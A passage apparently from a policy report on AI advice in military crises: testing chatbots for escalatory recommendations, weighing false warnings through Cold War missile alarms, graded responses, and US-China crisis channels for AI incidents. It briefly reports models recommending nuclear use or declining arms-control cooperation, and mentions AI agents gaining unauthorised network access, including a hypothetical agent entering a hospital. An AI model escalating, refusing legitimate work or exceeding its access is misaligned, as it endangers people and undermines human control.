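| Require alternatives | Check each answer for a workable option that reduces tension and one that seeks more information | More than 1% of answers lack either |
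| Look for forbidden advice | Search every answer for unlawful targets or unprompted nuclear use | A single confirmed case |

Some changes should alter the advice. A country with different allies or doctrine may need a different answer, so reviewers have to decide beforehand which changes are irrelevant.

Twenty runs are safer than five, which can easily miss a serious problem. A system that recommends force in an average of one answer out of five has a 33 percent chance of never doing so in five runs, but only about a 1 percent chance in 20. Consistent answers can still be escalatory. Gemini answered the escalation questions of Jensen and colleagues most consistently, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

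Buyers should test each kind of advice separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Its escalation score would have been of little use to an embassy that wanted help with a treaty.

Experts should judge whether a system meets the requirement for alternatives, because it can technically do so by adding "pursue diplomacy" to the end of every plan for a strike. They should check that the alternative specifies whom to call, what to offer and how long to wait, so that a staff could act on it. They should also look at where it appears, since the models in Payne's study had eight ways to make concessions on their list of options and never used one.

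If a system fails a test, the ban can be limited to the use that was tested. A model that gives erratic advice about force may still be good enough to translate documents, provided officers cannot ask it for courses of action through the same interface.

### What a pass would not show

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training, and that users apply flexible tools to tasks they haven't been tested on. A system that passed tests on maritime disputes might first be used in a real missile crisis. Tests that ask single questions may also miss problems that develop over time, as the rising tolerance for civilian harm in Drinkall's simulations suggests.

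Jensen and colleagues have released all of their scenarios so that other researchers can check the work. Models may since have been trained on those scenarios, so buyers need private ones for their own tests, as with other test data.

Passing such a test would not show that a model's advice will work. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting a coin toss, where more data reveals the odds but never the next result. Two restrained systems could also misinterpret each other if opposing commanders both relied on them, and testing one system alone would not reveal this problem.

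A system that gives restrained advice also doesn't protect against false reports. Suppose a system has passed every check, and an officer wrongly tells it that a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon. It may recommend stopping the ship with as little force as possible, which is reasonable given what it was told. Following that recommendation would still send armed people to board a ship that isn't carrying the parts.

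## Weighing a warning and limiting what it may set in motion

An officer who hears that a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon has to judge how likely the report is to be true and decide how much to do before finding out. Cold War missile-warning crews faced the same problem with far less time, and the American crews left detailed records of false alarms.

### What one warning is worth

The value of a warning depends on the base rate, or how often the event it warns of occurs. Suppose an adversary prepares a real attack in one week out of 1,000. A system raises an alarm in 99 percent of those weeks and in 1 percent of the other weeks. Over 100,000 weeks, the results are as follows.

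1. The adversary prepares an attack in 100 weeks and does not in the other 99,900.
2. The system raises an alarm in 99 of the 100 real cases.
3. It also raises 999 false alarms, which is 1 percent of 99,900.
4. It therefore raises 1,098 alarms in all, and 99 of them, or 9 percent, are real.

A commander needs to know the chance that an attack is coming if an alarm sounds. Many people would guess 99 percent, but that is the chance of an alarm if an attack is coming. Better detection would barely help. Even a system that never missed an attack would be right in only 9 percent of its alarms, because false alarms would still outnumber real ones ten to one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 would raise the figure to about 50 percent.

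Odds make the calculation quicker. Before the alarm, the odds of an attack are 1 to 999. An alarm is 99 times as likely in a week with an attack as in a week without one, so it multiplies the odds by 99, to about 1 to 10. A second, independent alarm of the same quality multiplies them by 99 again, to about 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance that the attack is real. If the second alarm is copied from the first, the chance stays at 9 percent.

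### When two reports count as one

Two warning systems are independent if a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Even a small overlap in what causes their false alarms makes agreement between them much weaker evidence that a warning is real.

| The second report | Chance that the event is real |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 91% |
| One false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both systems | 48% |
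| Half of false alarms have a cause that affects both | 16% |
| Copied from the first | 9% |

The shared cause may be a sensor, a database or a model. In the Chinese ship case, the claim about the cargo came from a single inference. If another office had given the same records to the same chatbot, it might well have received the same wrong answer and taken it for confirmation. Models from different companies are a better check, though they may have learned from much of the same public text. Provenance labels can expose copied sources, but they do not show whether two models tend to make the same mistakes.

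Testers can measure whether two warning systems make independent errors. If each system raises 100 false alarms on the same 10,000 harmless cases, chance alone would make about one of those alarms coincide. If 40 coincide, the systems are far from independent, and a commander should not count their agreement as two separate warnings.

The absence of a second alarm is also evidence. If a second, independent system should have detected the attack and reports nothing, the chance that the first alarm is real falls from 9 percent back to about one in 1,000. American missile warning relied on this kind of check. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor while radars tracked the missile itself, so a heat source that caused a false alarm from the satellites would probably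 not cause one from the radars.

The order of detections also matters. In June 1978, a computer error at one radar site set off a seven-minute emergency conference. That radar was among the last in the warning sequence, so other sensors should have detected any missiles earlier. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that this made an attack very unlikely from the beginning.

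### Where the starting figure comes from

Nobody knows the base rate of a surprise nuclear attack. In 1979, American command posts held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or one every four or five days. They held another 69 in the first half of 1980. None of the 147 involved an attack. The rule used for error-free trials in testing, three divided by the number of cases, gives an upper limit of about 2 percent on the share of such detections that are real attacks. Any lower figure has to come from a judgment about politics and the adversary's intentions.

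That judgment can outweigh the alarm. With the system described above, an analyst who puts the chance of an attack in a given week at one in 100,000 should put the chance that an alarm is real at 0.1 percent. A colleague who puts the chance of an attack at one in 20 should put the chance that the alarm is real at 84 percent. They could end up arguing about the warning data even though they disagree about how likely the adversary is to attack.

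An armed force should therefore have analysts write down their starting estimates, with reasons, before an alarm. Analysts may be right to raise these estimates in a crisis. But if they raise them because of a system's earlier reports and then treat its next alarm as fresh evidence, they may be counting the same error twice.

Even a correct detection can mislead. On 15 March 1980, American sensors detected real Soviet missile launches, and one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that officers ended the conference after five minutes, once they knew the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

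### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, the live display of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a simulated Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the error to software used to test the computers, which had somehow transferred its simulated attack to the live display, and not to someone loading the wrong training tape, as newspapers had reported. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure. They never established whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

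The attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that this made a local fault seem unlikely. But the screens all displayed data from NORAD, so they did not independently confirm the attack.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that what revealed the error was that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches (account attached to Odom 1979, in *NORAD False Alarm*). Officers noticed such inconsistencies within a minute and judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

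By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president on board. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown was much closer to the events, but he was defending his own department.

The alarms of 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent circuit. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending its command posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May, and nobody acted on it.

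The alarm on 3 June lasted much longer. SAC's screens showed two missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes the command had sent its crews to their bombers to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screens also showed 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's screens showed none, because its data took a different route. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

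The Pentagon's duty officer still convened a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Convening it automatically started preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the error recurred. Engineers had installed software to catch it, but the software failed. SAC's crews started their engines again and stood down after 17 minutes. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists this alarm among those that led to a threat assessment conference, but Brown's memo and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, both indicate that officers dealt with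 it before it reached that level.

NORAD's repairs were simple, though the danger had been serious. It changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a display that let staff see what NORAD was sending to the other posts, which they previously could not. It also built a separate $16 million test centre to keep simulations off the live system. A chatbot's answer formatted as a standard intelligence report creates the same kind of confusion as a test message that looks like an attack warning.

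SAC also changed its rule for starting engines. Previously, any indication of an attack was enough. *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper (Budura, 1980), says SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning, or until data arrived directly from the sensors. About four years later, GAO's testimony *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false warnings were still occurring.

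### Petrov's alarm

Much less is publicly documented about the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, and most accounts depend on what Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, said years later. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) describes a newly installed warning system that wrongly reported a small salvo of American missiles. Petrov said he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Brown's memo gives the length of the American alarms to the minute, but no public log does this for the Soviet one.

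In later interviews, Petrov said he had doubted the new system and thought a real first strike would involve many more missiles. His reasoning was sound, because a fault was more likely than a surprise attack to show so few missiles. But it would have failed in the American false alarm of 1979, when the display showed a mass attack. Comparing the display with an independent sensor works in both cases.

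| Date | Cause | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test scenario on the live display | 6 to 8 minutes | Satellites and radars had detected no launches |
| 28 May 1980 | Faulty circuit | 6 seconds | The display cleared |
| 3 June 1980 | Same circuit | 32 minutes | No detections, and screens that disagreed |
| 6 June 1980 | Same circuit, during a test | 17 minutes | No detections, and NORAD had no confidence in the display |
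| 26 September 1983 | Error in a new warning system | Not reliably known | Petrov's judgment |

### VRYAN and the war scare of 1983

While Petrov's system looked for missiles, the KGB was working on VRYAN, a computer program that tried to score the whole strategic balance. The name abbreviated the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, says the program was meant to warn when Soviet strength had declined so far that striking first might be justified. According to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the board counted more than 40,000 weighted elements in its database and thought Soviet leaders depended heavily on the program.

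The program became part of a dispute over Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The board believed that Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise. A historical study by the CIA (1997) also found that view closer to the truth than the theory that the fear was propaganda. National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents in which senior officials expressed such fears to varying degrees. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany, armed with nuclear weapons, stood on round-the-clock alert during the exercise.

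In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) disagrees. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he argues that the intelligence project that included the program was nowhere near operational in 1983 and that Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. He quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, telling his East German counterpart in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war."

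The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The aircraft alert is good evidence that Soviet forces took precautions, but it does not show that a computer prompted them. Leaders could have been afraid even while the program was unfinished. Miles has the stronger case about the program itself, because he could use Eastern archives that were closed to the board. VRYAN is therefore a poor example of a computer that nearly started a war.

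The KGB program's score for relative strength did not estimate the probability of an attack, since a stronger adversary may have no wish to fight. Its 40,000 elements were also not 40,000 independent pieces of evidence. The KGB had told its stations abroad to look for American preparations for war, and an office with those instructions is likely to find some. A program that adds up hundreds of such reports mostly reflects the fear that prompted them. A modern system that fuses thousands of feeds can have the same flaw.

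### A ladder of responses

In November 1979 and June 1980, officers recognised the errors within minutes, but aircraft had already taken off or started their engines. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua, argues that AI could widen the gap between receiving a warning and understanding it. Software can flag an unusual movement in seconds, but leaders need time to work out what it means. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, for example, other governments could detect the activity quickly but could not be sure whether it was a political signal, coercion or preparation for war.

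Phua's main point is that acting often requires less confidence than understanding. A leader who is unsure what a movement means may still raise readiness because doing nothing seems riskier. The adversary sees the precaution and responds, which appears to confirm the original warning. Phua offers no measurements, and his historical cases did not involve AI. But the mechanism is plausible, and faster warning could make the problem worse if forces move sooner while interpretation takes as long as before.

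He suggests asking whether others can see a response, whether it can be reversed, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows future options. The ladder below turns these questions into five proposed steps, which each force would have to adapt.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who may authorise it | How to reverse it | How an adversary may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
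| Verify internally | Any warning | Duty officer | Close the query and record the result | Will probably not notice |
| Alert privately | The warning has passed a check for known faults and copied sources | Senior officer on watch | Send a correction to everyone who received the alert | May detect unusual message traffic or learn of it later |
| Take reversible readiness steps | One credible source, and a specific loss that waiting could cause | Commander of the force, within limits set in advance | Stand the crews down, or let the order expire | As a precaution, or as the first stage of an attack |
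| Make visible movements | Two independent sources, and a review of innocent explanations | Senior commander, with a minister's approval | Recall the force and explain, though suspicion may remain | As coercion or preparation for war |
| Use force | Independent evidence of different kinds, with no serious contradiction unresolved | Head of government, or a commander under rules the government has approved | Nobody can reverse it | As an attack |

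Public threats and promises to allies belong in the same category as visible military movements, even if no forces move, because a government may find it harder to take back its words than to withdraw a squadron. The government can also call the adversary when it takes any step.

Each step in the response to a warning should need its own decision. In 1980, the Pacific airborne command post took off because one procedure triggered another, even though the reason for the flight had disappeared. Readiness orders should also expire, perhaps after 30 minutes, so that somebody has to justify renewing them. If an AI system drafts the orders, the software should block any order that goes beyond the step an authorised person has approved.

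The officials who judge a warning should not also command the response. Hart and Goldwater recommended this separation because both jobs are done under great pressure and involve different considerations. They admitted that almost nobody had studied the question formally. Still, a commander who has already prepared a strike has an obvious reason to believe the report behind it.

Steps taken privately in response to a warning can become public and cause trouble between governments. Five days after the 1979 alarm, which had lasted minutes, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not been informed. The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable, and Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought the reply gratuitously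 insulting.

Under this ladder, the claim about the Chinese ship would have justified privately alerting the regional commander and putting a boarding team on standby while analysts checked the manifest. But sending armed aircraft towards the ship would have required a second independent source, and no published account mentions one.

### When waiting costs more than a false alarm

One objection to checking a warning is that an adversary can exploit every minute it takes. In 1980, a land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a submarine-launched one could have arrived sooner. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Colonel Odom, woken by a call at four in the morning, later told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according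 to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The size of the possible loss should affect the decision. Let C be the harm from taking a step when the warning is false, L the extra loss from not taking it when the attack is real, and p the chance that the attack is real. The step is worth taking when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means p must be greater than C ÷ (C + L). The values of C and L in this table are invented.

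| Step | C | L | Required probability | Is one warning (9%) enough? | Are two independent warnings (91%) enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start bomber engines | 1 | 99 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Send aircraft towards the adversary | 1 | 4 | 20% | No | Yes |
| Launch a nuclear strike | 99 | 1 | 99% | No | No |

A warning that is probably false can still justify a precaution that does little harm if it is. Hart and Goldwater defended Strategic Air Command for starting its bombers' engines because bombers have only a few minutes to escape and starting their engines does not send them to attack.

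But L includes only the loss that this step would prevent if taken now. Launching missiles might save them from destruction in their silos, but it would not save the cities that incoming missiles were about to hit. The harm a nuclear attack would do is therefore a much better argument for protecting forces than for firing early. A country whose forces can survive a first strike and still respond also loses less by waiting, so its leaders have more time to check the warning.

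The formula should not be used to authorise a nuclear strike once enough systems agree. A third independent warning of the same quality would raise the probability to 99.9 percent, above the figure in the table, but a small, unnoticed cause of error shared by all three could invalidate that figure. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command cited by the National Security Archive, argued that American plans from the late 1970s to launch while under attack weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

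The harm from a false alarm is also easy to underestimate. Starting engines uses little fuel, but after the 1980 alarms journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and begin their own. An unnamed American defence official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". If this risk raises C from 1 to 25 in the first row of the table, the required probability rises from 1 percent to 20 percent, and one warning is no longer enough. Frequent false alarms also make crews less likely to believe a real warning, as Brown told Carter.

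Raising readiness is sometimes the more dangerous choice. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* recounts that during Able Archer 83, American Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots chose not to respond to signs that Soviet forces had gone on alert. The advisory board thought the officers in charge were right to do nothing, but said they had acted on instinct because nobody had told them what Soviet alerts might mean.

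The board wanted analysts to weigh each explanation by how likely it was to be true and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. In two 1984 estimates, American intelligence had dismissed the Soviet fear of war as propaganda. The board argued that even if propaganda was the most likely explanation, the danger of provoking a truly frightened adversary was too great to ignore.

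Checking a warning does not always take long. In the 1980 alarms, the readings from the satellites and radars were on the same boards as the false missile counts, so an officer only had to compare the two. Designers of AI warning systems can copy that arrangement by showing the original sensor reading, its time and any sensors that reported nothing beside the model's conclusion.

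## Setting up and using a crisis channel with an adversary

A crisis channel is a prearranged, authenticated line for urgent messages between adversaries. Even after checking a warning, a government may need to ask the other side what its forces are doing, or explain what its own forces have just done. If a false report inside a headquarters has caused a military move, the channel can help the adversary understand the move, but it cannot correct the report.

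### From telegrams to the hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had no direct line. On 26 October Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long private letter offering a way to end the crisis. The American embassy in Moscow received it in the late afternoon, but the last part reached the State Department almost twelve hours later. By the next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Moscow radio was broadcasting a second letter with a harder demand, that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The Soviet embassy in Washington also had delays. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

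The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It was a teleprinter link, despite the popular image of a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, so leaders had a written text and some time to think before answering. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The backup proved useful when a bulldozer in Denmark and, on another occasion, a farmer's plough in Finland cut the cable. Operators tested the line every hour.

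The hotline was first put to serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty by mistake, American carrier aircraft flew towards the ship, and Soviet commanders nearby could have mistaken them for an attack on Egypt. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow what had happened and that the aircraft were only going to investigate. It added that it hoped Moscow would inform the others concerned. Soviet forces could compare this explanation with what the aircraft did.

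### What a channel needs

Seven arrangements make a channel usable. Each has a simple test, and most of the tests involve making something go wrong on purpose.

| Requirement | What the two sides settle in advance | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Named, empowered people | Who answers, and what they may say without asking a superior | Ask the duty officer for a decision within those limits |
| Constant staffing | Shifts, including public holidays | Send unannounced tests at night |
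| Authentication | Secret keys, and a number and time on every message | Send a forged message and an old one in an exercise |
| Translation | Who translates, and a glossary for words such as "suspend" and "cancel" | Have two translators work separately and compare the results |
| Backup links | A second route with no cable, satellite or power supply in common with the first | Switch off the first route without warning |
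| Regular tests | How often to test, and how soon to acknowledge | Investigate every missed acknowledgement |
| Message types | Standard forms for likely events | Time how long staff take to complete one and get it approved |

A message also has to reach the people who need it. Norway's foreign ministry told Russia's weeks in advance that Norway would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They detected the launch and reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for what was reportedly the first time. A test of a crisis channel should therefore continue until the warning officer or ship's captain at the far end confirms receiving the message.

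### Leaders' hotlines, military lines and notification centres

| Type | Who uses it | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | Heads of government and their staffs | Explains intentions and settles major decisions | Leaders may be slow to agree on a text, or may refuse to talk |
| Military line | Defence ministers or regional commanders | Deals with ships and aircraft already close to each other | Governments often suspend it to protest about something else |
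| Notification centre | Duty officers who exchange standard forms | Gives routine notice of launches, exercises and accidents | Has little authority to negotiate |

The best-known notification centres are the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987 and opened the next year. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry, and both work round the clock. Under the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023. Most of these exchanges ended when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty that year, but Moscow said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

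Staff who exchange several messages a day know that the link works, which form to use and how the other side usually phrases things. An emergency-only line, such as a red telephone, gives its operators no such practice. For a suspected AI error, a notification centre is probably the best channel to use first, since its staff can send the facts within minutes while leaders decide what else to say. If aircraft are already close to each other, the regional commanders need to hear about the error at the same time.

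### When nobody answers

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. Its defence ministry said several days later that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. A defence telephone link had connected the two countries since 2008, and nothing suggests that any equipment failed. Their diplomats were also still exchanging protests.

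Better equipment would not have helped, but governments can prepare for a refusal to talk. They can send a written message that needs no reply, so that the other side has the facts even if its minister refuses a call. They can also keep several channels at different levels, since a government that forbids a ministerial call may still let duty officers accept a form. Neither method can make a government answer if it is determined not to.

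Frequent tests help staff distinguish a refusal to talk from a technical failure. If the other terminal acknowledged a test at 13:00 but an urgent message at 13:20 goes unanswered, the link has probably not failed. Staff can check by sending an automatic test. If the terminal acknowledges it, the equipment works, and the people on the other side may be refusing to talk or waiting for permission. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing could not reach anyone for hours, possibly because junior officials had no authority to speak before their leaders had agreed on a position.

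Chinese officials and scholars have also said they are wary of such lines because reliable crisis communication makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. The argument has some merit, but it applies best to operations that a government chose to carry out. Accidents are unplanned, so making them more dangerous does little to deter them.

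### What the United States and China agreed

According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about a US-China line for AI emergencies when they met American officials in Woodside, California, in 2023. Talks in Switzerland the next year went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". Interest revived in spring 2026 after Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, alarmed both governments.

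Economic officials handled much of the US-China dialogue on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September talks within the two countries' trade consultations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the chairs. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both.

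| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The U.S. and Chinese texts match closely, except that the Chinese text does not use the term "super intelligence." *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that this is President Trump's preferred term for AI and that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. The difference could matter if one side later argued that an ordinary image classifier or a small chatbot was too simple to count as super intelligence. An agreed definition, or a list of covered incidents, would prevent that argument.

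Both governments promised to establish a channel but did not announce that one was working. On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites the text of his speech, in which he said the channel would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

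### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but has less written support. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

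The Chinese account is also more general. Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The foreign ministry's version mentions no limits on military systems, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). The article also raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would count as human involvement, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

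The dialogue promised in September was separate from the Shenzhen summit. On 8 October China's foreign ministry declined to give a date for it and referred a reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. UDN later reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November, though no other outlet seems to have given that date. On 24 November *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the meeting as due that month. No public account appears to confirm that it had taken place by 28 November. Officials may have met quietly, postponed the meeting or not yet published anything about it.

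### Does the channel cover military systems?

The September announcement of a U.S.-China channel for AI incidents gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

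The phrase "AI incidents" could include military ones. But a Treasury secretary and a vice premier for the economy led the talks, and Bessent's description fits a company losing control of its model better than a staff officer believing a chatbot. Most of the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* have civilian cases in mind. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at a consulting firm, says the likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson, however, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

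Suppose American forces had boarded the Chinese ship because a chatbot misidentified its cargo. If the new channel's scope is read broadly, it would cover the boarding as a serious incident involving an American model. On a narrow reading, the boarding would be a naval incident in which a model gave a wrong answer, and the commander would need the older military lines, which China has refused to use before. Until the two governments settle the scope, publicly or privately, military planners should not count on the new channel.

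A better trigger for a notice would be any unintended military movement, whatever its cause. Officials learned late that the AI had played a part in the ship report, and finding the cause of such an error can take weeks. A duty officer who must prove that AI was responsible before sending a notice will usually send it too late.

### A message about a suspected error

In this invented example, helicopters have approached a merchant ship because of a doubtful report. The message would use the agreed form and include a number, a time and an authentication code.

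> **Message 1, 14:20 UTC, unintended military movement.** At 13:55 UTC two of our helicopters approached your merchant ship at the attached position. They were acting on a report about its cargo that we now believe may be wrong. We have cancelled the boarding, and both helicopters have turned back and will stay at least 20 nautical miles from the ship. We do not yet know what the ship is carrying or what caused the error. Software may have contributed. We are checking whether other orders relied on the same report. One surveillance aircraft will pass north of the ship at about 14:40 UTC and will not descend. Our destroyer will keep its present distance. We will send our next message by 15:20 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new.

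The receiving side can check the most important claims on radar. If the helicopters keep approaching, either the message is wrong or the order has not reached the pilots, and the receiving side should urgently ask which. The notice about the surveillance aircraft keeps the receiving side from mistaking an innocent flight for a second attempt.

The sender admits uncertainty because an early explanation may turn out to be false. If the first message had blamed software and the second an analyst, the other side might reasonably doubt the next explanation. Without the promised time, the other side could not tell whether forty minutes of silence meant that staff were still checking or that someone had changed the plan.

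Prepared message forms save time in a crisis. A helicopter flying at 120 knots covers two nautical miles a minute. If staff need 15 minutes to write a message, 15 to get it approved and five to deliver it, the helicopter travels 70 nautical miles before the other side can begin to translate. With a prepared form that a duty officer is allowed to sign, the same steps might take eight minutes, during which the helicopter travels 16 nautical miles. In either case, the order to stop the helicopter must go out before the message explaining its flight.

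Machine translation could save a few more minutes, but it could also introduce the kind of error the channel is meant to correct. A person fluent in both languages should compare any machine translation with the original before a commander acts on it.

### Prompt disclosure or protecting secrets

A complete explanation of an AI error might reveal an intelligence source, a weakness in a military system or a way to deceive it. Officials therefore have reasons to wait until they know exactly what they would be disclosing. But while they wait, the adversary will interpret the consequences it can already see.

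In March 2022, an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan after what India later called a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. No AI was involved. India took two days to acknowledge the incident publicly, and Pakistan complained that it had not been informed immediately, although the two armies have a hotline. Pakistan did not retaliate, but restraint would have been much riskier if the missile had hit a city or the two countries had already been fighting.

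In most military cases, the sender can disclose the effects of an incident while keeping its cause secret. The example message gives times, positions, movements and what has stopped, most of which the adversary can observe anyway. It leaves out the analyst, the chatbot and the intercepted communications. Governments should approve beforehand what may be disclosed and what must be withheld, so that a duty officer does not need to consult every agency whose secrets are involved.

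Deciding what to disclose is harder in cyber incidents. If an American AI agent enters a Chinese hospital's network through an unknown software flaw, the hospital may need to know about the flaw to remove the agent. Disclosing the flaw would protect patients but also give Chinese intelligence a tool that might work against other networks. The United States could first provide the affected addresses, the time of entry and a way to block the agent, then reveal the flaw once the manufacturer had a repair ready. If people could die before then, the case for immediate disclosure is much stronger.

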